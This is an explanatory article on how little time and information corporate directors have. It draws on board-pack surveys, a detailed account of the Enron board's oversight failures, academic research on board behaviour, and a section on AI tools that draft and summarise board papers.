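# How little time and information corporate directors have, and what changes when AI prepares their board papers

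## How corporate boards get their information, and how much time they have

A board of directors oversees a company on behalf of its shareholders. In a large listed company, most directors are non-executive (Americans call them outside directors), which means they work part-time and are not among the company's managers. They meet perhaps six to eight times a year. They learn about the company mainly from papers prepared by management, meaning the chief executive and the other full-time executives whom the board appoints and oversees. The managers therefore write most of the material that directors use to judge them.

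Researchers who interviewed directors decades ago already described this arrangement. AI systems can now draft the board papers, shorten them for a director who is pressed for time, and write up the meeting afterwards. In some companies they also do part of the work that the papers describe.

### What a board does and who sits on it

Under the corporate governance principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, a board guides strategy, monitors management and answers to the company and its shareholders. In practice the board appoints the chief executive and sets their pay, approves the budget and the accounts, and decides on large purchases. Writers on boards usually divide this work into monitoring and advising, though the same directors do both, often in one afternoon. A board monitors when it judges the chief executive's performance, and it can dismiss them as a last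 resort. It advises when it helps with a decision, such as whether to buy a competitor.

British and American companies have a unitary board, on which executives and non-executives sit together. German companies have two boards, a management board of executives and a supervisory board of non-executives, which often includes employee representatives. Supervisory board members also work part-time, so they face much the same shortage of time and information.

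The *2025 US Board Index* (2025), by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart, draws on the filings of 488 companies in the S&P 500. The average board had 10.7 members, of whom 9.2 were independent, meaning roughly that they had no significant tie to the company apart from the directorship. On 65% of the boards, the chief executive was the only member who was not independent. Other executives attend meetings to present their papers, but they report to the chief executive. On 39% of the boards, the chief executive was also the chair, who runs the meetings and has the most influence over what the board discusses.

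Boards give much of their detailed work to committees of about four directors. The audit committee, which deals with the accounts and the auditors, is usually the busiest. Others handle executive pay and the search for new directors. Each committee has its own meetings and papers.

### The board pack and the minutes

Before each meeting, directors receive a set of papers called the board pack. It might include a report from the chief executive, the latest financial results, an update on risks, several proposals that need approval, and appendices. The company secretary (called the corporate secretary in the United States) assembles the pack, arranges the meetings and usually writes the minutes.

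*Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026) describes how papers reach a board. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, the professional body for company secretaries, produced this guidance with Board Intelligence, which sells software and advice to boards. The company secretary and the chair first agree on an agenda, and the secretary asks for papers. A manager who knows the subject writes each paper, and a senior executive, called its sponsor, is responsible for the content. The secretary may check the draft and send it back, and the chief executive may also want changes. The secretary then compiles the papers into a pack and sends it out, now mostly through a secure website or app, and ideally at least five working days before the meeting.

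Each step in preparing board papers can go wrong. Only 56% of the organisations in the guidance's data give authors a clear and detailed brief, so many managers guess at what the board wants. Those who are unsure tend to include everything, a habit that one finance chief called "saturation bombing". One company secretary told a roundtable that the secretary's team did not review papers, and that the executive sponsors who should have checked them generally lacked the time. Only 48% of organisations always get papers to directors five working days before the meeting.

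Directors also have sources other than the board papers. They question managers in board meetings, talk to them between meetings, and hear from the external auditors. Some also visit factories or branches. Staff or executives may also escalate a serious problem, which means passing it up to the board without waiting for the next scheduled report. But escalation too depends on someone inside the company deciding that the board should know.

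The minutes are the written record of what the board considered and decided. The secretary drafts them after the meeting, the chair normally comments, and the board approves them at its next meeting. They are usually a condensed account. They matter most when something has gone wrong, because a court or regulator will then use the pack to establish what the directors were given and the minutes to establish what they did about it.

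### Why management knows more, and how that differs from capture

Management knows much more about a company than the board that must judge its work, a situation called information asymmetry. Their different jobs create this gap. Executives work in the company every day and have staff who collect figures for them. According to Spencer Stuart's index, the average S&P 500 chief executive has been with the company for 19.9 years, while the average independent director has served for 7.8, a few days at a time. Management also chooses what goes into the board papers. Directors can ask for more on any subject in the papers, but it is hard for them to ask about a subject nobody has mentioned.

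Board papers on technical subjects are even harder for directors to judge. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches for losses that a faulty computer system, Horizon, had wrongly reported. Pantelides, in *The state of board effectiveness in 2025*, cites Alice Perkins, a former chair, who told the public inquiry that she "wasn't familiar with the IT language" and did not have the same instincts about IT as about subjects she knew. A director in that position may read a paper carefully and still not know which statements to challenge.

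Board capture occurs when directors who should oversee management have come to serve its wishes. This may happen because the chief executive in effect chose them, because they feel loyal, or because they depend on management for information and have stopped looking beyond it. Capture differs from information asymmetry, which concerns what directors know. A board of the chief executive's old colleagues might understand the business thoroughly but never vote against the chief executive, while directors with no such ties might be willing to dismiss the chief executive but not know there was any reason to.

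Independence rules address directors' loyalty but do little about their lack of knowledge. Ann Mulé and Charles Elson, of the University of Delaware's Weinberg Center, made this point in the First Quarter 2014 issue of *Directors & Boards* magazine, warning of the "management knowledge-captured board". Independent directors who lack expertise in the company's industry have no ties to management but still depend on it to understand the company. Independence and expertise can also conflict, since the people who know an industry best have often worked in it and may have ties to its companies.

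### How many hours directors have

S&P 500 boards met an average of 7.1 times in the year that Spencer Stuart's index covers, down from 8.1 ten years earlier. The median board met six times, and audit committees met 8.1 times. Pantelides gives a similar count in the 2025 article, with eight full board meetings a year and five meetings for each committee. At companies with a turnover above £100 million, a board meeting lasted 3 hours and 48 minutes and covered 11 items, or about 21 minutes per item.

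Independent directors spent more than 300 hours a year on board work, up from fewer than 250 a decade earlier, according to the latest figure from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), the American directors' association (Sikora 2025, in *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*). Sikora doubts that the number can rise much further, because directors who spent far more time at a company would begin to look less independent of it.

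Other counts are lower. Spencer Stuart (2024) reported 242 hours for directors of American public companies and 148 for those of private ones. Its public-company figure the year before was 321 hours, but that came from a follow-up survey with only 95 respondents, so the apparent fall may be due to sampling. Both counts include travel, and all the figures are directors' own estimates. A range of 240 to 320 hours seems fair. A manager who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours a year, so a director with 300 hours has about 15% of that time to oversee all the company's managers.

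Reading takes up only part of that. JD Supra's *NACD Governance Survey Reports On Top Board Priorities*, a lawyers' blog post on an NACD survey from about 2015, breaks down a total of 248 hours:

| Activity | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| Board and committee meetings | 73 |
| Reading reports and other materials | 61 |
| Travel | 38 |
| Informal conversations with management | 30 |
| Director education | 19 |
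| Public events and everything else | 28 |

Directors spent about a quarter of their board time reading, and half as much again talking informally with the managers whose reports they had read.

### How much of the pack that time covers

The average board pack in 2025 was 220 pages long, 27% longer than in 2019, according to the July 2026 guidance from the Chartered Governance Institute and Board Intelligence. The time directors set aside for reading has not grown with it. Pantelides puts it at around four hours per meeting, but calls that figure anecdotal. In the survey behind the guidance, 63% of respondents were not confident that directors had fully read and digested the pack.

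Board Intelligence also supplies a reading speed. In the 2025 article Pantelides says that the average director can read up to 30 pages of board papers an hour. The sum is then short:

- 30 pages an hour × 4 hours = 120 pages
- 120 of 220 pages = 55% of the pack
- 220 pages ÷ 30 pages an hour = 7 hours 20 minutes for the whole pack

At 30 pages an hour, a director with four hours leaves about 100 pages of the average pack unread. In 2019 the same four hours would have covered 69% of the average pack. At companies with a turnover above £500 million, where the 2025 article gives an average of 294 pages, they cover 41%. Thirty pages an hour is also near the fast end of the guidance, which estimates that a full reading takes between seven and 20 hours. At the slow end, 11 pages an hour, a director would read 44 pages in four hours, a fifth of the pack. These figures don't include time for taking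 notes or checking one paper against another.

These inputs are uncertain. The reading speed and the four hours are estimates from a firm that sells board software and benefits if packs look unmanageable. The survey's 1,857 respondents were not a random sample. Many came through a self-assessment tool for board papers, and may well have been unhappy with their papers already. The older American figures allow a rough check on the four hours. Spencer Stuart's averages suggest that an S&P 500 director on the board and its audit committee had about 17 meetings in 2015. Spread over those meetings, the 61 hours of reading in the NACD survey come to about 3.6 hours each. That is roughly consistent with the four-hour estimate, though the two samples differ and many directors sit on a second committee.

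Directors are often more content than these sums suggest. In NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2024), 62% of public-company directors rated their board packs as very or extremely effective, and 74% of those in Spencer Stuart's 2024 survey said they had enough time in meetings for the topics that mattered. The difference may partly reflect who answered, since the British survey included company secretaries as well as directors. It also reflects the question, because a director can find a pack useful without finishing it. A sensible director will skim the routine papers and study the two or three that matter. Ten directors who skip different pages may cover the whole pack between them. But they can miss an important fact if they all skip the appendix that contains it, or if the paper it appears in looks routine. A director's satisfaction with a pack reveals little about what management left out of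 it. An Australian court took a stern view of long packs in its 2026 judgment on The Star Entertainment, a casino company.

### Where AI comes in

A language model is an AI system that can write, summarise and answer questions. Developers train it on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and then train it further to follow instructions. It can turn a manager's notes into a finished paper, or a 40-page paper into half a page, in seconds. Its prose is usually fluent even when the content is wrong, so readers can't judge a paper's accuracy by its style. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks and then reports the result. An agent asked to review overdue invoices, for example, might search the accounts system, write to the customers and report what it found and did.

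AI can affect the information a board receives at four points. A manager can use a model to draft a paper or its opening summary. A director, or the company secretary on the directors' behalf, can use one to summarise the pack, which is tempting when 100 pages of it are unread. The secretary can also use one to turn a recording of the meeting into draft minutes. Lower in the company, AI agents can do the work being reported and write the first account of it. The same information might pass through all four stages if an agent reports to a manager, one model turns the report into a board paper, a second condenses the paper for a director, and a third drafts the minutes of the discussion. A detail left out at an early stage would then be missing from the later ones.

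Some people who know boards well expect AI to narrow the gap between directors and management. Jørgensen (2026) argues in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* that directors can now do analysis that only management had the means to do before, and so can spend more of the meeting challenging management. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI tools to boards, though the argument is reasonable. How much AI helps depends largely on what information the director's tool can access. A model that reads only the board pack may find a contradiction between two papers, but it can't recover a fact that management left out of both.

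Boards currently use AI mostly to summarise board papers and tidy up minutes, according to Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers around 30,000 board meetings a year (Birchall, 2026, *Bots in the boardroom*). Some companies have gone further. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first FTSE 100 company to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its boardroom, reportedly for planning agendas and for analysis before high-level meetings.

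Surveys differ widely on how common this is. *OnBoard says board AI policy key, but lags behind in adoption* (MacAndrew, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of more than 500 directors and executives by OnBoard, another seller of board software. It found that 92% of directors used AI for board work, up from around 69% a year earlier. *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (Governance Intelligence, 2026) describes a survey by Board Intelligence and the Society for Corporate Governance, an American association of corporate secretaries and company lawyers. In that survey, only 10% of organisations used AI to prepare, compile or distribute board materials or to document meetings, and another 46% were exploring or testing it.

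The two results are compatible if directors use AI on their own while the company's official process does not. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), based on a survey with the same Society in March and April 2026, supports that reading. The respondents were mainly corporate secretaries and company lawyers, the people who send out the board packs. Asked whether directors had used AI for meeting work in the past six months, 71% of the 73 public-company respondents did not know, rising to 85% at mid-sized public companies. Most therefore could not say whether directors read the papers or an AI summary of them. The sample is small and came from one association's membership.

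Directors have little way of knowing whether staff used AI to prepare their board papers. Pantelides reports that staff already do so without telling anyone, and quotes a roundtable participant who asked, "How do you know whether somebody has used AI?" In Deloitte's survey, 51% of public companies had no AI policy specific to the board, and only 8% had set any expectation that someone would review AI output or check it against its source.

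## The Enron board, 1997 to 2001: what it was told and how long it spent

Enron, an energy company in Houston, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, when it was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States. Two investigations then examined its board papers and minutes, and recorded in detail what the directors received and how long they spent on it.

*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) examined Enron's dealings with partnerships that its own executives ran. The three men were a committee of Enron's board. Because Herbert Winokur had chaired the board's Finance Committee during the events, the passages that judge the directors give only the views of William Powers and Raymond Troubh. The committee could not compel anyone to testify, and several central figures refused to discuss most of the events. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published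 a second account, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*, in July 2002. Its staff had subpoenaed more than a million pages and interviewed 13 past and present directors. Five of them also testified under oath at a hearing in May. The subcommittee published that hearing under the same title.

### Five regular meetings a year

Enron's board held five regular meetings a year, plus special meetings, usually by telephone. Each regular meeting was spread over two days. Committees met on the first day for one to two hours each, and the full board met on the second day, also for one to two hours. Directors typically sat on three committees. They told the subcommittee that they spent between two hours and two days preparing for each meeting.

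These figures allow a rough estimate for a director whose three committees all met on each occasion:

- Meetings: 5 × (1 board + 3 committees) × 1 to 2 hours = 20 to 40 hours a year
- Preparation: 5 × 2 to 16 hours = 10 to 80 hours a year
- Total: 30 to 120 hours a year

The estimate leaves out travel and special meetings, which American directors include in the 240 to 320 hours they report today. Even so, a director at the lower end of the estimate gave Enron less than one working week a year.

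Between meetings, the directors had little contact with each other or with the company. They routinely dealt with fewer than a dozen senior officers and did not usually meet without management. The Audit Committee did offer Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, time without management present. But the committee's chair rarely spoke to Andersen outside a meeting, and the other members the subcommittee interviewed never did.

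These directors were well qualified and well paid. Robert Jaedicke, the Audit Committee's chair, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. Another member, Lord Wakeham, was a chartered accountant who chaired an audit committee elsewhere. In 2000 Enron paid its directors about $350,000 each in cash and shares, more than twice the average at large American companies.

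### The vote of 28 June 1999

In June 1999 the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, asked the board to let him run an investment partnership, LJM1, that would do business with Enron. He would then have an interest on both sides of each deal. Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from a company that dealt with Enron unless the chief executive found that the arrangement would not harm Enron's interests. Kenneth Lay, the chief executive and chair, made that finding and asked the board to ratify it, which company rules did not require.

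The idea of a board vote may have come from Andersen. One of its accountants wrote in an email that the plan was terrible from a business point of view, and asked why "any director in his or her right mind" would approve it. The lead partner on the Enron account agreed, and replied that Andersen would accept the venture only if the board discussed and approved it. Directors later cited Andersen's involvement as one reason they were comfortable with Fastow's partnerships, so the board and the auditors were each treating the other's approval as a safeguard.

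LJM1's first deal concerned Enron's shares in an internet company, Rhythms NetConnections. Enron had bought them for $10 million and they were now worth about $300 million, but it could not sell them before the end of the year. It had already counted the gain as earnings, so it would have to report a loss if the price fell. LJM1 was to provide a hedge, meaning that it would cover such a loss, but it would rely mainly on Enron shares supplied by Enron to pay. If both share prices fell together, LJM1 might be unable to pay and Enron would bear the loss.

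Directors received the papers by fax three days before a special meeting held by telephone. The Finance Committee, which normally examined such proposals first, had not reviewed this one. Fastow disclosed the conflict of interest in his slides. He would manage and partly own LJM1, and he asked for a waiver of the code. He described a hedge "at no cost to Enron" and a $50 million cash payment to Enron. On two slides he promised that he would not benefit from Enron's shares.

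The slides proposed no controls over later dealings between Fastow's partnership and Enron, and they included no independent opinion that the price was fair. According to the minutes, which Powers and colleagues examined, Fastow told the directors that an accounting firm would provide one. PricewaterhouseCoopers delivered it on 17 August, seven weeks after the deal closed.

The meeting lasted one hour. The directors also dealt with a stock split, a larger share plan, a new corporate jet, a power plant in the Middle East and a reorganisation of the company. If they divided the time equally, they spent ten minutes on LJM1, about half of what boards of larger companies now give an average agenda item. Jaedicke later explained that they hurried because the quarter would end two days after the meeting, and Enron did not want to report on it with the Rhythms shares unhedged.

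The subcommittee concluded from the minutes that the directors had discussed little. But minutes are condensed. Powers and colleagues learned from interviews that directors had discussed how a later partnership would look to the public, which the minutes don't mention. The length of the meeting is therefore better evidence of how much the directors discussed than the lack of recorded questions.

Directors said afterwards that they had thought they were approving a single deal with fixed terms, and so saw little need for controls. Yet according to the minutes, Fastow had told them that LJM1 might negotiate to buy other Enron assets. In September it bought a stake in a Brazilian power plant. The terms of the first deal also changed, and LJM1's payment rose to $64 million. The board had named Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, to represent the company if the terms changed, but Powers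 and colleagues found no evidence that either had approved the change.

### The controls directors believed in

Fastow returned in October 1999 with a much larger fund, LJM2. This time the Finance Committee met for 90 minutes and discussed the conflict of interest. Several directors reasoned that Enron's business units would protect their own interests, because their results depended on getting a good price and they could sell to someone else. Powers and Troubh thought this assumption plausible, though it failed in practice. The committee recommended LJM2, and the full board approved it unanimously.

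The directors did not ask for the document that Fastow was using to attract investors. In it he named two other Enron finance officers, Michael Kopper and Ben Glisan, as principals of the fund, although neither had permission to take part. He also advertised his access to inside information about Enron's assets. One director, Robert Belfer, received a copy in the post and threw it away without reading it.

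Most directors told the subcommittee that the controls had settled any worries about the conflict. By February 2001 they believed in a long list of them. The two investigations found that the main ones had worked badly or not at all:

| Control | What happened |
|---|---|
| The chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer approve every deal | The first mainly checked that the right managers had signed, and the second looked at risk. Neither judged overall fairness. |
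| Skilling approves every deal | Many approval forms lacked his signature, and he denied that he had to approve the deals. |
| Enron's negotiators do not report to Fastow | In at least 13 deals, they did. |
| The Audit Committee reviews the deals every year | It went through a short list each February with the chief accounting officer. |
| The Finance Committee reviews the deals every quarter | It did so once. |
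| The Compensation Committee reviews what Fastow earns from the partnerships | No director obtained a figure until October 2001. |

For its first annual review, in February 2000, the Audit Committee had a single sheet that listed eight deals, each described in ten words or fewer. A year later it had two pages listing 12 deals. The subcommittee put each review at 15 to 30 minutes, an average of 1.5 to 3 minutes for each of the 20 entries across the two reviews. Powers and colleagues reported 10 to 15 minutes per review, or 1 to 1.5 minutes an entry. The committee never asked for the approval forms, which were usually only a few pages long. A reader could have noticed the missing signatures, although some boxes on the forms came already ticked.

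The review of Fastow's earnings might have exposed the most. The Finance Committee asked for it in October 2000, and Charles LeMaistre, chair of the Compensation Committee, took it up. He asked Enron's head of pay for the outside income of all the top officers, without naming Fastow, to avoid starting gossip. He asked twice, got nothing, and let the matter drop. A year later, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on the partnerships, he and another director telephoned Fastow, who said he had made $45 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes, and the board put Fastow on leave the next day.

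### What management withheld

All 13 directors the subcommittee interviewed rejected the finding that they had failed in their oversight. At the subcommittee's hearing, Winokur called a directorship "a part-time job" and argued that nobody could blame directors for problems others had hidden from them. Jaedicke quoted Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, who had said that when he served on audit committees he did not know what to ask a finance chief to find out what was wrong. The subcommittee answered that much of what was wrong had been visible to the board, and listed more than a dozen warnings from February 1999 onwards.

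Two decisions from late 1997 show that each side is partly right. In November the board's Executive Committee held a conference call to approve loan guarantees for Chewco, a partnership that was buying into an Enron joint venture. Fastow described Chewco's structure, and Kopper was on the line. Powers and colleagues found no sign that either man had mentioned that Kopper managed Chewco and had invested in it. In December the board approved an entity called Whitewing. When the board later moved Whitewing off Enron's balance sheet, it pledged Enron shares to support $1.4 billion of related debt. Directors received regular reports as Whitewing bought at least $2 billion of Enron's assets, and none claimed to have been misled about it.

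The directors' case is strongest on what happened after they had approved the LJM partnerships. Powers and colleagues found that managers and auditors had withheld important facts:

- The list of deals for 1999 had eight entries when there had been ten. The list for 2000 left out assets that Enron had sold to the partnerships and then bought back.
- In May 2000 Fastow told the Finance Committee to expect LJM2 to return about 18% a year. In October he gave LJM2's investors a projection of 51%.
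- In February 2001 two of the entities that were supposed to cover Enron's investment losses owed it about $175 million more than they could pay. By March the shortfall was about $500 million, and managers propped the entities up with some $800 million of contracts for Enron shares. Nobody appears to have told the board.
- On 5 February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to discuss serious concerns about the partnerships. Two of those who reportedly attended met the Audit Committee a week later and did not mention them.

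The last item is the best evidence in the directors' favor. Powers and colleagues were told that the committee had spoken to the auditors without management present and had asked whether they had any concerns. If so, the committee was right to put that question to the auditors, but it did not get an answer.

### What directors saw and did not pursue

The entities that ran short of money were called the Raptors. Enron built all four on the same principle as the Rhythms hedge and used them to hide almost $1 billion in investment losses. When it wound them up in late 2001, the charge to earnings and a related accounting correction set off its final collapse.

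The Finance Committee had considered the first Raptor in May 2000. The presentation was five pages long, so length was not the obstacle it would be in the Star Entertainment case. The first risk on the last page was "Accounting scrutiny". During the discussion, the corporate secretary wrote by hand, "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility." This meant Enron would still bear the losses, but they would no longer show in its reported profits. Powers and Troubh thought this should have led to detailed questions. They added that the presenters were confident and that the committee had heard Andersen was comfortable.

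In an update at the same meeting, Fastow reported that he spent three hours a week on the partnerships, which some directors took to mean that he was not earning much from them. He also credited LJM2 with over $2 billion of cash flow for Enron in its first six months. Norman Blake, a director, told the subcommittee that he had noticed the figure. Neither he nor anyone else asked how Fastow could have produced it in three hours a week.

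Other items on the subcommittee's list are weaker. In February 1999 Andersen gave the Audit Committee a page that rated several of Enron's accounting practices as high risk. The lead partner wrote in private notes for the meeting that many "push limits", and a colleague's lawyer confirmed that the partners had discussed this with the committee. Jaedicke did not recall this and remembered the auditors as usually expressing comfort. Both accounts may be right. The lead partner's note began with the statement that Andersen was "on board with all of these", so a director could easily have heard the warning as approval.

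The two investigations disagree about the third Raptor, which nobody brought to the board for approval. In February 2001 two committees received a list with the entry "Raptors I, II, III, IV", although directors knew of only three. The subcommittee argued that someone should have asked about the extra one. Powers and Troubh did not blame the board, because the committee had reason to think that all four were very similar. Asking would have been easy, but one line in a list is a much weaker warning than the slides of May 2000.

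The evidence supports the directors on Chewco, the third Raptor and the rescue of March 2001. It supports the subcommittee on Whitewing, the first Raptor and the decision to let Fastow run the partnerships at all. That decision looked unwise even on the facts the board had. It also made much of the later concealment possible, because the board then relied on Fastow and his colleagues for news of deals in which he had an interest. Once the board depended on them, better questions might not have been enough. When LeMaistre asked Fastow in October 2001 whether any employee besides Kopper had benefited from the partnerships, Fastow said no, which was untrue. He would have found it harder to explain away documents such as the approval forms and LJM's reports to its own investors.

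### What the case can show about boards

On paper, Enron's directors had the expertise to understand much of what they approved. The subcommittee concluded that they had knowingly allowed risky accounting, but Powers and Troubh thought many of them had not understood the Rhythms and Raptor deals. Either way, despite their qualifications, they did not look beyond what management told them. They could challenge management on other matters. John Duncan, a former chair of the Executive Committee, testified that in September 2001 the board had declined to approve the purchase of two paper mills for more than $300 million.

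The directors' independence is harder to judge. Most were outside directors, and Powers and colleagues found no evidence that any director had a financial interest in the partnerships. But according to the subcommittee, a majority of the outside directors had other financial ties to Enron. Enron paid one of them $493,914 for consulting in 2000, and Enron and Lay had given nearly $600,000 in five years to a cancer centre that two others had led. Several directors were close friends of Lay. The board therefore showed signs of capture as well as a lack of information, and it is unclear from the record how much each contributed.

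Enron's collapse alone also cannot show that short meetings cause failures. Jaedicke testified that most audit committees met for a few hours several times a year, so many companies that survived presumably had boards with similar timetables. The investigators also knew that Enron had collapsed when they picked the warnings out of hundreds of boxes of documents, whereas directors had seen them one at a time over nearly three years. More time might not have changed the main decision, since LJM2 still passed after a 90-minute committee meeting. Finding out whether busy or badly informed directors generally do worse requires studies that compare many boards.

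## What interviews, minutes and natural experiments show about directors' time and knowledge

Long before Enron's collapse, researchers who wanted to know how boards in general worked had begun by asking directors.

### What directors told interviewers

Myles Mace, a professor at Harvard Business School, interviewed company presidents and outside directors in the United States during the 1960s, and published *Directors: Myth and Reality* in 1971. He found that most directors did not choose the president (in those days usually the chief executive), set the company's strategy or ask searching questions. The belief that they did was the myth in his title. The president picked the directors, drew up the agenda and decided how much to tell them. Directors still gave advice, and managers prepared their proposals more carefully when they knew they would have to present them to the board. A board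 might also take charge in a crisis, such as the president's sudden death.

Many of the directors Mace interviewed were presidents themselves and thought it bad manners to embarrass another president in front of his staff. Others felt they didn't understand the business well enough to ask a sensible question and were afraid of looking foolish.

In the late 1980s Jay Lorsch, also of Harvard, and Elizabeth MacIver surveyed and interviewed directors of large American companies for *Pawns or Potentates* (1989). Directors now took the job more seriously, but the chief executive usually chaired the meetings and still controlled the agenda and the information. Directors accepted much of this because they recognised that only full-time executives had the time and knowledge to run a company. Unwritten rules also discouraged them from criticising the chief executive in a meeting, or from sharing their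 doubts with each other outside it. Lorsch wrote 25 years later that boards had been "acting more like pawns" than the potentates the law intended, though they had improved in the years since, which included Enron's collapse in 2001.

Interviews depend on memory and candour, and directors may exaggerate their own contribution. That makes their admissions that they stayed silent more believable, since few people would invent them. But interviews can't show how often directors stay silent, or on which subjects.

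### The minutes of 11 Israeli companies

*What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) is a quantitative study of board and committee minutes from 11 Israeli companies in which the state held shares. The minutes cover one year for each company between 2007 and 2009, with 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings recorded over 4,758 pages. Unlike the condensed minutes of Enron's board, they record what each person said.

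Miriam Schwartz-Ziv coded all 2,459 items by hand, assigning each to one of 23 topics and noting whether the board made a decision or only received an update. For each decision, she recorded whether the board followed the chief executive's proposal fully, partly or not at all, and whether the vote was unanimous. She also noted whether the board had more than one option, asked for more information, or took an initiative of its own, such as revising the details of a lease or writing a new policy. The table gives averages across the companies.

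| What the minutes recorded | Share |
|---|---|
| Items on supervisory topics, such as audit or the accounts | 67% |
| Items that were only updates | 61% |
| Items on which the board asked for more information | 8% |
| Items on which the board took an initiative | 8.1% |
| Decisions that offered more than one option | 1% |
| Decisions that did not fully follow the chief executive's proposal | 2.5% |
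| Decisions without a unanimous vote | 3.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 3.3% as the rate of disagreement with the chief executive, but in the body 3.3% is the share of votes that were not unanimous. Boards fully went along with the chief executive in 39 decisions out of 40.

At 63% of meetings, the board asked for information, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal at least once. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach therefore describe boards as "active monitors". That is a little generous, because meetings averaged six items and a board could qualify by asking for one update. The 67% for supervision also depends on how the researchers sorted the topics. They counted approving the last meeting's minutes as supervision, but dismissing an executive as management.

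One company in the sample lost a major strategic partner and had to find another. Its chief executive negotiated with the candidates, chose one and told the board afterwards. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. Another board spent parts of two meetings on which employees should get company cars, compared the company's policy with those of other firms, and wrote a new one. Across the sample, boards rejected or changed 4.5% of proposals on personnel and benefits but only 1% of those on business matters. Directors may have left business decisions to management because they thought that was management's job. They may also have challenged the proposals they understood, such as those on company cars.

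Two of the boards considered similar plans to fund early retirement for many employees. At the first company, a director asked about the cost of the new staff. The chief executive gave a single figure without explaining what it included, and the board approved the plan almost at once. At the second company, the chief executive supplied a detailed breakdown, but the board still wanted to know who would qualify and which jobs the company would fill again, and it postponed approval until the next meeting. The first board may have asked for less information because a single figure gave it little to question.

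Some disagreements also don't show up in votes. Two other boards thought the chief executive's budget was far too high. One made the chief executive rewrite it. The other backed down when the chief executive called the demand close to a vote of no confidence, so its decision counts as agreement. In another company, the operating figures got so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. The directors took many months to agree that they wanted a replacement. Some of them then told the chief executive, who found another job, and the company publicly thanked the chief executive for a significant contribution.

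State ownership limits how far these results apply to other companies. The state owned nine of the 11 companies outright and about half of the other two. Ministers appointed the directors, and reappointment did not depend on results. The companies paid directors only $185 to $350 a meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active, which is plausible, although Enron's directors were very well paid. On the other hand, Israeli law barred these chief executives from sitting on the board, which should have made it easier for directors to oppose them. The minutes also leave out conversations between meetings.

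### Why researchers look for accidents

Interviews and minutes cannot show whether a lack of time or knowledge makes companies perform worse. The obvious approach is to compare companies with busy and less busy directors, as *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?* (2004) did for a large sample of American industrial firms. Companies where most outside directors sat on three or more boards were less profitable and had a lower market value relative to their accounting value. Their boards were also less likely to replace the chief executive after bad results.

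But companies don't get their directors at random. Able people receive more invitations to join boards, so a busy director may also be an unusually good one. A chief executive who dislikes supervision may look for directors with little time, and a company may add independent directors because it is in trouble. *Going Overboard?*, a paper on why studies of busy boards disagree, found that results changed greatly when researchers compared each company with itself over time instead of with other companies. On balance, its results still pointed to worse performance at companies with busy boards.

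Economists have therefore looked for natural experiments, in which an outside event changes a board's membership or workload for reasons unrelated to the company's results. Most of these studies measure performance by return on assets, which is profit as a share of what the company owns, and Tobin's Q, which is roughly the company's market value divided by the accounting value of its assets.

### When outside directors find it hard to learn about the company

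The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron and other scandals, required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors. New stock exchange rules soon required a majority of the whole board to be independent. Some companies already met these standards, while others had to add outsiders. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used this difference to estimate how adding outsiders affected company performance.

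They expected the answer to depend on how hard it was for an outsider to learn about the company. They could not observe this directly, so they treated a company as hard to learn about if few stock market analysts followed it, if the analysts' profit forecasts were far from the actual result, or if the forecasts differed widely.

On average, adding outsiders made no difference. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas's 2007 draft, which covers 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005, gives the sizes of two effects that cancelled out. They are for a rise of one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies, in the share of outsiders on the board:

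| | Information easy to get | Information hard to get |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | up 1.6 percentage points | down 2.2 percentage points |
| Tobin's Q | up 11% | down 17.8% |

A company that earned 10% on its assets would therefore earn 11.6% in the first case and 7.8% in the second. These effects are very large, and the published figures may differ from the draft's, though the published abstract reports the same pattern. Boards also seem to take the problem into account, since companies that were harder to understand had fewer outside directors to begin with.

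The main weakness is that information is measured by analysts' forecasts, which show how well investors can predict a company's profits rather than what directors know. Many analysts followed Enron until shortly before it failed, so by this measure it would probably have looked easy for outsiders to understand. The difficulty of getting information can also change. Armstrong, Core and Guay (2013), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, found that companies became more transparent after the rules made them add independent directors. If so, new directors can reduce their own ignorance by demanding more disclosure.

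The rules may also have changed how information moved around the board. Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2016), in *Death by Committee?*, studied how boards increasingly gave work to committees made up only of independent directors. They found signs that this put barriers between those directors and the executives on the board, and estimated that Tobin's Q fell by an average of 4.1% after the reforms. The harm that Duchin and colleagues measured might therefore come partly from separating outside directors from executives, and not only from the outsiders' lack of knowledge.

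### Deaths on other boards

*Distracted Directors* (Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel, 2014) uses the deaths of board members to separate the effect of directors' time from that of their talent. Suppose a director sits on the boards of a retailer and an airline, and a colleague on the retailer's board dies. If the two served on the same committee, the survivor probably has to take over some of the colleague's work and has less time for the airline. If they served on different committees, the survivor's workload should hardly change. The paper compares how the share prices of companies like the airline moved in the two cases. Both groups of directors held several board seats and had lost a colleague, so differences in talent between busy and less busy directors should not affect the comparison.

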